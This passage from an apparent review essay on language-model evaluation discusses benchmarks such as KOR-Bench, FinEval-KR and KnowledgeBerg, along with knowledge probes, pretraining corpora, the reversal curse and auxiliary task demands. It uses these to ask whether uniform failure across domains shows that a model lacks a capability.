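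KORGym's headline scores also need care because they can hide uniform failure, which is visible only in the raw scores. For each game, Shi and colleagues rescale the results so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and if all the models tie, each gets 0.5. Every model in the table of raw scores got zero in Spider Solitaire, so each receives 0.5 for it. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model overall, has a score of 29% for strategic reasoning, and about a third of that comes from Spider Solitaire.

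### Whether invented rules are harder

When a rule contradicts what a model has learned, the model sometimes gives the answer it learned. GPT-4o got 8% of the counterfactual questions wrong, giving the real-life answer on 4.8%, and o1-preview got 7.2% wrong, giving the real-life answer on 5.2%. If each question had three equally tempting wrong options, only about a third of the errors would be real-life answers, so prior knowledge does affect the results. But the effect was small for these strong models, and the counterfactual questions were still the easiest in the benchmark for them. Models could also often correct these mistakes. When Ma and colleagues asked a group of models to find and fix their own errors, the counterfactual answers had the highest correction rate, 44% in the first round.

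Like beliefs, problem-solving habits can interfere. Shi and colleagues told models not to use certain approaches, such as writing code or applying a well-known algorithm, and average scores went up. Their explanation is that models otherwise rely too much on pretraining material full of such examples. Banning mathematical methods, however, lowered most models' scores or left them no better.

Most of the points that models lost on KOR-Bench had little to do with conflict between the rules and prior knowledge. Ma and colleagues took the models through five difficult ciphers one step at a time. The models made few errors when encoding characters or dividing up the text, but they failed nearly every step that involved rotation or required filling in or reading off text in an order that depended on a condition. These are spatial operations on a line of text, so a zero on such a cipher is evidence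 about how well a model handles them, and only weak evidence about whether it can follow a new rule.

Meaningless words avoid conflicts with learned facts, but they also remove familiar content that can help with reasoning. People rely on such content too. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, most people choose the wrong cards when testing a rule about letters and numbers, but most choose correctly when a rule of the same form is about under-age drinking. The first result alone doesn't show that people can't test a conditional rule. Similarly, a model that fails only on invented terms may still be able to do the reasoning being tested.

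### Supplying the facts

Researchers can also keep the domain content in a question and give the model the knowledge it needs. *FinEval-KR* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 200 short finance problems, each of which needs a single formula. The models saw either the question alone, the question with a list of the variables and their values, or all of that plus the formula. The researchers added irrelevant material to the less informative prompts so that length wouldn't explain differences in scores.

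| What the prompt contained | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| Question, variables and values | 72.4% | 80.5% |
| Question, variables, values and formula | 85.9% | 92.5% |

Dou and colleagues attribute the whole rise to knowledge. But the variables and their values were already in the question, so listing them helps a model that misreads problems, whether or not it knows any finance. Only the formula is new information, and it raised GPT-4o's score by 12 points, less than the 16 from listing the variables. Even with the formula and every number, GPT-4o got 7.5% of the problems wrong, and the smaller model got 14.1% wrong. Missing facts can't explain these errors, since the models only had to substitute and calculate.

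Dou and colleagues' main benchmark has 9,782 Chinese questions on 22 branches of finance. They supplied facts only after a model had failed. A second model, acting as judge, found the first faulty step in the answer and named the knowledge that seemed to be missing. The tested model then tried again with that knowledge in its prompt. The original error counted as a lack of knowledge if the model now succeeded or got further before going wrong, and as a failure of reasoning if it went wrong at the same step.

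The resulting reasoning score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model did not miss for lack of knowledge. This score and the model's accuracy together give the share of each kind of error. GPT-4o answered 68.5% of the questions correctly and had a reasoning score of 80.7%, so it missed about 15% of the questions for lack of knowledge and 16% through faulty reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the 18 models, the shares were about 5% and 7%.

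Whether a failure counts as a gap in knowledge depends on what the judge calls knowledge. In an example from the paper, a model calculates a monthly payment with the annual interest rate of 6% when it should have used 0.5% a month. The judge lists the missing knowledge as the fact that fixed monthly payments require the monthly rate. A model that can set up the calculation probably knows this, and reminding it nearly points out the mistake. The second attempt can also succeed by luck, since the models sampled their answers with some randomness, and a lucky success counts as a gap in knowledge. Finance experts who reviewed the judge's attributions found 93% of them correct, but their review doesn't show whether the second attempt would have succeeded without the help.

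The main risk of supplying facts is therefore giving away part of the reasoning. In the botany item, a prompt that mentions only the larch and the dawn redwood reveals which trees are special. It is safer to give the same kinds of facts about all six trees before the model answers, without saying how those facts relate to the rules.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* also measures resilience, or success with false prerequisites. It tests for causes as an experiment does, by changing the prerequisites and holding the rest of the task fixed. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tag items unaided and 85% with correct facts. Missing or unused knowledge then explains 65 of the 80 points it lost, and the other 15 need another explanation. If the prompt falsely says that larches keep their needles, a model that goes by the prompt will leave the larch untagged and score nothing for resilience, even though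 it applied the rules correctly.

The same deference to the prompt would earn full marks on a counterfactual question in KOR-Bench. Success with false facts therefore measures whether a model checks what it reads, and should not be averaged with the other scores. The false version is still useful, because if the larch drops out of the answer and nothing else changes, the model is evidently combining the supplied facts with the rules. This is Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, applied to the facts instead of the question.

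### Testing the facts separately

A knowledge probe is a question about a fact the task depends on, such as "Is a larch a conifer?" The task stays unchanged, and the probe goes in a separate conversation so that it doesn't prompt the model to use that fact in the task.

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, gave paired probes and tasks to six models, from the small Llama 3.2 to OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each task a model read a clinical premise and decided whether a statement followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither ("neutral"). The tasks covered four kinds of reasoning:

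- *causal attribution*, or telling whether a treatment caused an outcome or merely came before it;
- *compositional grounding*, or judging whether a drug, dose and schedule together suit a particular patient;
- *epistemic verification*, or checking a clinician's diagnosis against the evidence;
- *risk state abstraction*, or weighing how harmful an event would be as well as how often it happens.

In one item, a woman with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. The statement to be judged is that this will improve her blood sugar control, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. The intended answer is "contradiction", because the dose is dangerous for her. A separate true-or-false probe contains the claim that the dose is dangerous and the reason why, and a control probe contains the claim that it is acceptable.

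The models averaged 92% on the probes. Jullien and colleagues report that the models averaged 25% on the tasks, although the scores in the paper's table average about 21%. On compositional grounding, the models averaged only 4%. They gave much the same answer to an item each time, so the errors were systematic. Jullien and colleagues conclude that current models often have the relevant clinical knowledge but lack the structured internal representations needed to use it reliably.

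The low scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. Random guessing among three labels would score 33%, so a score of 4% means the models consistently chose a different label from the one marked correct. On the risk tasks, o3 scored zero, while Llama 3.2, a far smaller model, got about a quarter right. The models may have interpreted the labels differently. By the benchmark's own definition, a statement contradicts a premise only if the two can't both be true. A dangerous dose of metformin might still lower the woman's blood sugar, so "neutral" is a defensible answer. The causal tasks have a similar problem. Their template labels the claim that a drug works a "contradiction" if the trial had no control group, but the discussion of the results treats "neutral" as correct. A disagreement about labels could lower the scores in all four kinds of reasoning.

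Some of the errors look like real failures to use a known principle. In one trial, 8 of 20 wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with a cream, but there was no untreated group for comparison. One answer concluded that the cream had sped up healing, even though the models almost always recognised in the matching probe that the trial did not prove this. However, each kind of reasoning had only ten items, so even a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

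Apart from the reasoning involved, the probes also differ from the tasks in that they require only a true-or-false answer and include the relevant consideration. A model can correctly judge that kidney disease makes metformin dangerous even if it did not recall this when given the patient's case. The easy items in the exceptions battery, such as "the gardeners tag only the conifers", mostly avoid this problem.

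*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *completeness* (whether the model has the knowledge), *awareness* (whether it recognises which knowledge the question calls for) and *application* (whether it reasons correctly with that knowledge). Failing to see what a question requires is a failure of awareness. In the botany item, completeness would be knowing that larches drop their needles, awareness would be realising that the model has to check this for every conifer, and application would be applying the second exception.

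The benchmark has 4,800 multiple-choice questions in ten domains, and each depends on a complete list that the question doesn't mention. To compare two groups of constellations, for example, a model has to know all 88, classify them and count. The models also have to write out the lists in separate questions. Eleven open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, scored between 5% and 37% on the lists, by a measure that penalises both omissions and false entries. They answered between 16% and 44% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 10% to 12.5% for guessing.

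Zhang and colleagues found that models did no better on questions whose lists they could write out. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.002, and they infer that much of the failure lies in awareness and application. Retrieving documents for the models raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points, which is surprisingly little if missing facts were the main problem, unless the search returned the wrong documents.

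The lack of a link between list scores and question accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Qwen3.5-27B answered the most questions correctly, 44%, but scored only 12% on the lists, while Mistral Small scored 33% on the lists and answered 20% of the questions correctly. Pooling such different models can hide a link that exists within each one. A model may also stop a list early even though it knows the remaining items. Some multiple-choice questions don't need the whole list, so the list test can show gaps that didn't affect the answer.

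### One item in three versions

The exceptions battery can combine these methods by giving each item in three versions. The first is the botany item as it stands, where the model has to recall the facts. The second adds them:

> The Scots pine, larch, Norway spruce and dawn redwood are conifers. The larch and the dawn redwood drop all their needles for the winter, and the other two keep theirs. The oak and the holly are not conifers. The oak loses its leaves in winter and the holly keeps them.

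The third replaces everything that could call up knowledge of trees:

> The keepers of a depot tag every dalp except morvs, but they do tag morvs that are teft. The depot has six dalps: a brin, a cosk, a fendle, a garp, a hulm and a jick. Only the brin, fendle, hulm and jick are morvs, and only the cosk, fendle and jick are teft. Which dalps do the keepers tag?

The answer is the cosk, fendle, garp and jick, which replace the oak, larch, holly and dawn redwood. Like the oak, the cosk is teft but not a morv. A model that simply lists everything teft will miss the garp, so the garp blocks the same shortcut as the holly. To keep the versions similar in length, the researchers can add a few irrelevant sentences to the first one, as Dou and colleagues did.

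In the table, a model passes a version if its score across all the items in that version reaches the threshold set in advance. A result on one item is not enough to support any of these interpretations.

| Facts recalled | Facts supplied | Invented terms | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | The model has the facts and can apply the exceptions. |
| fail | pass | pass | It can apply the exceptions, but lacks the facts or doesn't think of them. |
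| pass | pass | fail | It can apply the exceptions to familiar things. Strange words get in the way, or it relies on associations between familiar ones. |
| fail | pass | fail | It succeeds only with familiar things and all the facts in view, so the ability may be fragile. |
| fail | fail | pass | It can apply the exceptions, but beliefs about the real things override the supplied facts. |
| pass | fail | pass | The added facts cause the trouble. They may be wrong, ambiguous or badly placed. |
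| pass | fail | fail | The first pass is suspect. The model may be using a shortcut, or false beliefs that happen to give the right answer. |
| fail | fail | fail | The capability may be missing, or a shared obstacle may affect all three versions. |

Knowledge probes help interpret the second row, where a model fails with recalled facts but passes with supplied ones. If the model passes the probes, it evidently had the facts and did not use them, and if it fails the probes, it probably lacked the facts.

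Writing three versions of each item takes less than three times the work, because the invented version of item 7 has the same form whether it started as botany or music. Twenty invented items can therefore serve all 12 domains, and a program can produce more by changing the words. Most of the extra work is in the supplied facts, which a specialist has to check for all 240 items. If each item starts a new conversation, models can't learn from one version to the next as human volunteers could, so no other precautions against this are needed.

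A model that fails all three versions has failed twice despite being given every fact it needed, so a lack of domain knowledge doesn't explain the result. An obstacle common to all three versions could still explain it, because they use the same three rules, the same kind of instructions, the same answer format and the same scoring program.

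## What a model trained on web text already knows

The argument from uniform failure depends on the model having the knowledge each task needs. In the exceptions battery, for example, the model must know that a larch is a conifer and a saxophone is a woodwind. Knowledge probes can check such facts one at a time. If a model was trained on much of the public web, it is mostly safe to assume without probing that it knows common facts, but less safe to assume it knows rare ones. The size of the training text is also weak evidence that the model has ever seen anyone use the facts in the way the task requires.

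### How much text

A *pretraining corpus* is the text a model learns from before developers train it to follow instructions or solve tasks. Developers measure its size in tokens, and several published their totals in 2025. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Moonshot AI reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick, though these counts include images as well as text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no totals for their leading models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who publish a total usually don't disclose what the corpus contains.

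To compare this with a human life, take someone who hears and reads 50,000 words a day, which is as much as five and a half hours of non-stop speech at 150 words a minute. Over 60 years that comes to

50,000 × 365 × 60 ≈ 1.1 billion words

A token of English averages about three quarters of a word, so Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are roughly 27 trillion words, or 25,000 such lifetimes. Kimi K2's corpus comes to a little over 10,000 lifetimes. These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because web corpora contain code, many languages and a lot of repetition. A word count also leaves out what a person learns by looking at things and handling them.

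### Facts, demonstrations and formats

A corpus can contain many facts but very few demonstrations of the capability being tested or examples of the task's format. A field guide supplies a fact when it describes the larch as a conifer that sheds its needles. A tax guide may work through a rule, an exception and an exception to the exception to calculate what a particular household owes, which demonstrates the capability that the exceptions battery tests. A puzzle page where the reader has to pick which of six listed things get a tag is an example of the task's format.

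Almost every page about larches repeats the same facts, but few pages demonstrate how to apply a rule to trees. People rarely write out the steps of something they find easy, and gardeners who tag trees by a rule usually don't write down how they applied it. The number of pages about trees could grow tenfold without adding one that applies nested exceptions to trees. Most of the web's demonstrations of nested exceptions are in law, tax and grammar, so a model's ability to apply them to trees depends largely on whether it can learn a procedure from one subject and use it in another.

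Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to trace reasoning back to its sources. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and asked which training documents had made the models' answers more likely. The direct way to find out is to remove a document, train the model again and compare, which is hopeless for millions of documents. They used an approximation from statistics called an influence function:

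influence of document *x* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*x*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The last term, ∇L(*x*, θ), describes how training on the document changes the parameters, and ∇*f*(θ) describes how the log-probability of the answer changes with the parameters. H is a matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. A score of 1 means the document raised the log-probability of the answer by 1.

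Researchers scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each by their influence on two models' answers to 80 questions per model. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half were simple mathematics questions involving two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics questions it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, and the highest-ranked documents for slope questions included pages that worked out the solution in code or formulas. The factual questions showed no similar overlap in which documents influenced them.

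Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrated them, rather than retrieving stored answers. This fits the distinction between facts and demonstrations well, but the study tested only kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, so it isn't direct evidence about why models fail. The shared influence also held only between problems of the same mathematical type. A page on slopes helped with other slope problems, but the study left open whether a page on tax allowances would help with a problem about trees.

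Later work has taken up the idea with artificial data, using "procedural" to mean sequences generated by an explicit algorithm rather than web pages that explain a procedure. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of these sequences improve particular algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained briefly on such data before ordinary pretraining on language, code or mathematics do better in several of these areas. The sequences contain no facts about the world, so the models must gain something other than domain knowledge from them. This makes it more plausible that a procedure can carry over between subjects, although neither paper shows a worked example in one domain helping with a task in another.

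For formats, the nearest evidence comes from Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, who trained small models from scratch on four web corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. Nearly all the words in the benchmarks occurred in every corpus, but with different frequencies. To measure the mismatch they used the cross-entropy

−Σ *Q*(*w*) log *P*(*w*)

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of a benchmark's words that are the word *w*, and *P*(*w*) is the same share in the corpus. The lower this number was for a corpus, the better the models trained on it did on that benchmark.

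The researchers then ranked the documents in one corpus by how far each lowered the cross-entropy for a group of seven tests, and trained models on the top 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. Accuracy on the seven tests rose with each cut, but accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. Training text that resembles a test can therefore raise the score on that test without changing other abilities. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format, because word frequencies also reflect subject and style. The models were also tiny by current standards.

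### What the web is about

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 categories by topic and 24 by type of page.

| Topic | Share of tokens | Type of page | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | Personal blog | 22.9% |
| Politics | 7.9% | Product page | 11.5% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | News article | 9.0% |
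| Health | 6.5% | Comment section | 8.3% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | Knowledge article | 3.6% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | Tutorial | 3.6% |
| Industrial | 1.7% | Academic writing | 2.7% |

Sport gets nearly twice as much text as science and technology, a category that includes all of mathematics. The industrial category, which covers manufacturing, mining, farming and utilities, gets 1.7%. But a small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. If tutorials made up 3.6% of a corpus the size of Qwen3's, they would come to 1.3 trillion tokens, or almost 900 of the lifetimes above. Tutorials are short on variety more than volume, since they include cooking recipes and do-it-yourself instructions, which demonstrate some procedures very often and others hardly at all.

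Developers can change the mix of topics in web text before training on it. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix that would most help small models on two benchmarks. For MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, the search favoured science and academic writing. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description, often of an everyday activity, it favoured home and hobbies, with several times as many tutorials. A mix designed for both benchmarks raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.6%. The topic shares of the raw web are therefore only a rough guide to what a model was trained on, and developers who keep their corpora secret may have changed them a lot.

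### Which facts models recall

The clearest evidence on frequency comes from OLMo-7B, an open model whose training corpus anyone can search. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". The correlation between the logarithm of that count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. In English, the model reached about 80% accuracy after roughly 209 billion tokens, an eighth of the training they followed, and improved little after that. Accuracy in most other languages stayed well below the English level, because knowledge acquired in English only partly carried over.

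They also tried to predict from frequency alone which facts the model would recall. In English, the best rule predicted success for any fact with at least 108 documents and was right 82% of the time. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success for every fact would have done almost as well. Frequency describes the trend across many facts much better than it predicts the result for any one of them.

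Recall also depends on the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models from four families, they fitted the quality of the lists, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

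where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of papers on the topic in a public catalogue, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The catalogue had about 1.2 million papers on climate change, but only 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. For those two topics the formula gives:

| Model size | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
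|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with one another. Facts that occur often leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. By the formula, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout, though Smith and colleagues give the figure as 50 trillion. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.43 on that topic.

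Model size and topic together account for 60% of the variation in these scores, with size accounting for more than topic. But the study covers only one type of fact, in English, and the number of papers in a catalogue is only a proxy for how often they appear in the training text. A topic with 32 papers also has few right answers, so naming ten of them is hard for reasons other than memory. The smallest models appear to fill in a template instead of recalling papers. One with 8 billion parameters used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics.

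*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a significant gap on knowledge tests between the model's large Pro version and its smaller Flash version. The paper describes the gap as expected, because models with more parameters retain more from pretraining. The gap doesn't appear on every test. Pan and colleagues found the two versions only two percentage points apart.

Pan and colleagues built their test from rare facts on which published sources disagree. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. A model gets full marks for a question only if it gives every documented answer and no wrong ones. Averaged over 32 models, complete recall varied widely with the subject:

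- people, organisations and events: 38.7%
- digital content and entertainment: 32.1%
- news and public information: 22.7%
- government and civic affairs: 12.0%
- consumer products and services: 6.2%

The last figure understates how much the models had learned about the products. On another 62% of the product questions, they gave one of the documented answers and omitted the other. Counting those, they recalled something correct on about two thirds of the questions, an average that includes some very small models. The three strongest models gave a wrong answer or none on fewer than 3% of all questions. They had evidently learned something about nearly every one of these obscure facts, even though the facts were chosen from pages that a standard quality filter would throw away.

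*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives a much bleaker impression. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident. The highest accuracy was 39%, shared by GPT-5 and Grok 4. The main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so answers that are right half the time add nothing on average. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, or 49% of all questions, so it scored about −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8.

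Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them out on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The 39% scored by the best models of November 2025 therefore doesn't measure how much of law or medicine they had learned. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the differences between fields are a more lasting result. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, so even leading models had different gaps. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has the facts it needs for tax law can't rely on its average over all subjects.

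### Facts that a model has but can't retrieve

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. They tested GPT-4 on a large set of celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of questions that named the parent and asked for the famous child. The training data usually states such a fact in one direction, and the model can use it mainly in that direction.

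In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures persist in newer models, and whether a model that fails lacks the fact or has stored it but can't recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and either let it finish the sentence or asked a direct question. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. For example, one fact was that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, so the model had to name the club in two questions and the band in the other two.

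By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25% to 33%. Obscure facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones but far less likely to be recalled, often by more than 25 points. Reverse questions were still harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise the right answer even when they couldn't produce it. When they reasoned first, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. The reversal curse therefore persists, but in the best models it is mostly a problem of retrieval, which they can often overcome by reasoning.

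The size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on each test and question, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to recall only 66% (0.9⁴), even though the recall questions were no harder for it than the storage tests. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. The definitions also don't explain why models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, or why multiple choice removed that difference.

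A knowledge probe in a task battery should therefore run in the same direction as the task. The tagging items name trees and require the model to supply their properties, which is the easier direction. If the model instead had to identify a tree from its description, a correct answer to "Is a larch a conifer?" would not show that it could do so. Researchers should also let the model reason before it answers, in both probes and tasks, unless they want to test it without reasoning.

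### What web text leaves out

Some knowledge never gets into writing. An experienced baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, and a recipe that says "until smooth and elastic" can't fully convey that feel. Much other knowledge is written down but private, such as hospital notes, company accounts and engineers' messages about a broken machine. Crawlers also capture some web pages only in part, because the rest is behind a paywall or a login, or because the text merely accompanies a video. Wettig and colleagues gave these pages their own category.

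The web also has many finished products and few records of how people made them. Scientific papers generally omit the experiments that failed, and published programs seldom come with a record of the debugging behind them. Forum threads and software revision histories preserve some of this process, but the longer a project takes, the less of the intermediate work people are likely to publish. A model tested on month-long projects in 12 fields could therefore face the same gap in its training data in every field. It would have seen many finished reports, designs and programs, but hardly any complete accounts of how people produced them.

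Training after pretraining fills some of these gaps. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, which teaches it common task formats. Many then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model thus produces the intermediate steps that the web lacks. This works most easily where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and is harder where success is a matter of judgement or takes weeks to show. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, reports that the smaller Flash version beat the previous best open model at mathematical and coding reasoning, even though it trailed the larger version in knowledge.

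Later training also makes it harder to know what a model has practised. When pretraining was nearly all of a model's training, researchers could search an open corpus for demonstrations of nested exceptions. A commercial model may have worked through thousands of such problems after pretraining, or none, and outsiders can't check. It is therefore fairly easy to test whether a model failed because it lacked demonstrations if the model is open and its training data is published, but for most other models the answer is close to guesswork.

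### When missing facts could explain a row of zeros

The exceptions battery draws on botany, cooking, tax law, chess and other subjects widely covered on the web, and it mostly needs well-known facts about them. But suppose a model could recall only 70% of those facts. Calderon and colleagues found a rate close to that for leading models without reasoning, on harder facts and by a strict standard. If the gaps were independent, the model would know all six facts for about 12% of the items, or 28 out of 240, and it would get those right if it could apply the exceptions. The expected number of such items would fall below one only if recall dropped below about 40% across the battery. If the gaps were clustered, so that the model tended to know either all the facts for an item or none, it would know all six for even more items.

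Missing facts can therefore greatly lower a model's score, but on familiar subjects they would rarely reduce it to zero in every domain unless the model was very small. They easily could if the subjects were as obscure as research on rural school dropout. Supplying the facts in the prompt is still worthwhile, because it lets testers check the effect of missing facts directly instead of estimating it.

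A lack of demonstrations in the training data could produce zeros in all 12 domains. Every item has the same logical form, so a model that had never learned to handle an exception to an exception would fail them all, however much botany or tax law it knew. Uniform failure would still correctly show that the model lacked the capability, but the cause would be its training data, and training on suitable examples might fix it. This explanation is unlikely for nested exceptions, since worked examples are very common on legal and tax websites. It is far more plausible for long projects, because the web seldom shows how people did the work.

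## Causes of failure that act in every domain

A model that can handle an exception to an exception may still fail in all 12 domains of the exceptions battery if the instructions confuse it, it runs out of room for its answer, or the scoring program has a bug. Adding more domains does little to rule out these shared causes, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a capable model has a 5% chance of meeting a shared obstacle that makes it fail everywhere. Otherwise, as in the earlier calculation, it has an independent 30% chance of lacking the facts in each domain. Its chance of failing in all of *n* domains is then

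0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ

That comes to about 34% for one domain, 8% for three, and 5% for 12 or even a hundred. After the first few domains, researchers gain more by looking for shared obstacles than by adding more domains.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary factors* for causes of failure other than a lack of the competence being tested. They distinguish extra task demands, limits on how much a model can compute while it answers, and interference between mechanisms inside the model. Problems outside the model, such as broken questions and faulty grading, can also lower a competent model's score.

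### Extra demands of the task

An *auxiliary task demand* is a difficulty in a task that is unrelated to the capability being tested. Removing one is different from making the test easier. Hu and Frank (2024) use arithmetic as an example in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems also requires the model to read.

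A model's score can depend on how it is tested, as tests of grammar show. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can check whether it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". They can also ask the model which sentence is better English, but answering requires understanding the question and reporting a judgment as well as knowing the grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these methods on six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3.5. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. They concluded that wrong answers to questions about grammar are not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar.

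Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three models to judge sentences and reported low accuracy and a bias towards answering yes. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) turned the same materials into pairs of sentences and compared the probabilities the models gave them. This revealed knowledge that the models' answers had not shown. The linguist Roni Katzir objects that extra time and resources can't help a model recover from a mistake as they help a person, an objection that also came up earlier over nested sentences. Hu and Levy reply that examples in the prompt, or a chance to reason before answering, can correct such mistakes.

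Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on number patterns, trick questions, word prediction and grammar. Each test had a more demanding version and a less demanding one. The gap in scores between the two versions was generally smaller for larger models, although the trend was not statistically clear for the trick questions. A small model that fails in every domain is therefore more likely than a large one to have failed because of the form of the test.

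The trick questions also show how a less demanding test can overstate a model's ability. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The low-demand version only checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the coat's correct price, $1.50, than to the tempting wrong answer, $3. The small models rated correct answers slightly more likely than tempting ones, but they rated strange answers more likely than either.

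Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on nested sentences by comparing the probabilities of singular and plural verbs in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The largest was close to perfect on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are…". When the researchers added three words to make "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are…", all four sizes chose the wrong form of "holds" more than half the time. This happened only when "man" was singular and the nouns on both sides were plural, so the models were making a consistent mistake rather than guessing. Lakretz and colleagues interpreted this as a weakness in handling recursion, and a longer argument followed.

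*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes Lampinen's retest with examples in the prompt. Lampinen gave two or eight example sentences to two versions of the model Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. With two examples, which conveyed less than the instructions given to people, the smaller version did at least as well as people. Chinchilla is larger and newer than GPT-2, the model in the original study, so comparing the two studies does not separate the effect of the examples from that of the model. But both versions of Chinchilla improved further with eight examples instead of two, when only the prompt had changed. Chinchilla and GPT-2 are both outdated, so the dispute now matters for its method.

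In one type of analogy puzzle, *abcd* becomes *abce*, and the solver must decide what *ijkl* becomes. Most people say *ijkm*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the models relied on similarity to their training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they shuffled up to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles people remained accurate, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. On the most complex ones, both people and models did poorly even with the normal alphabet.

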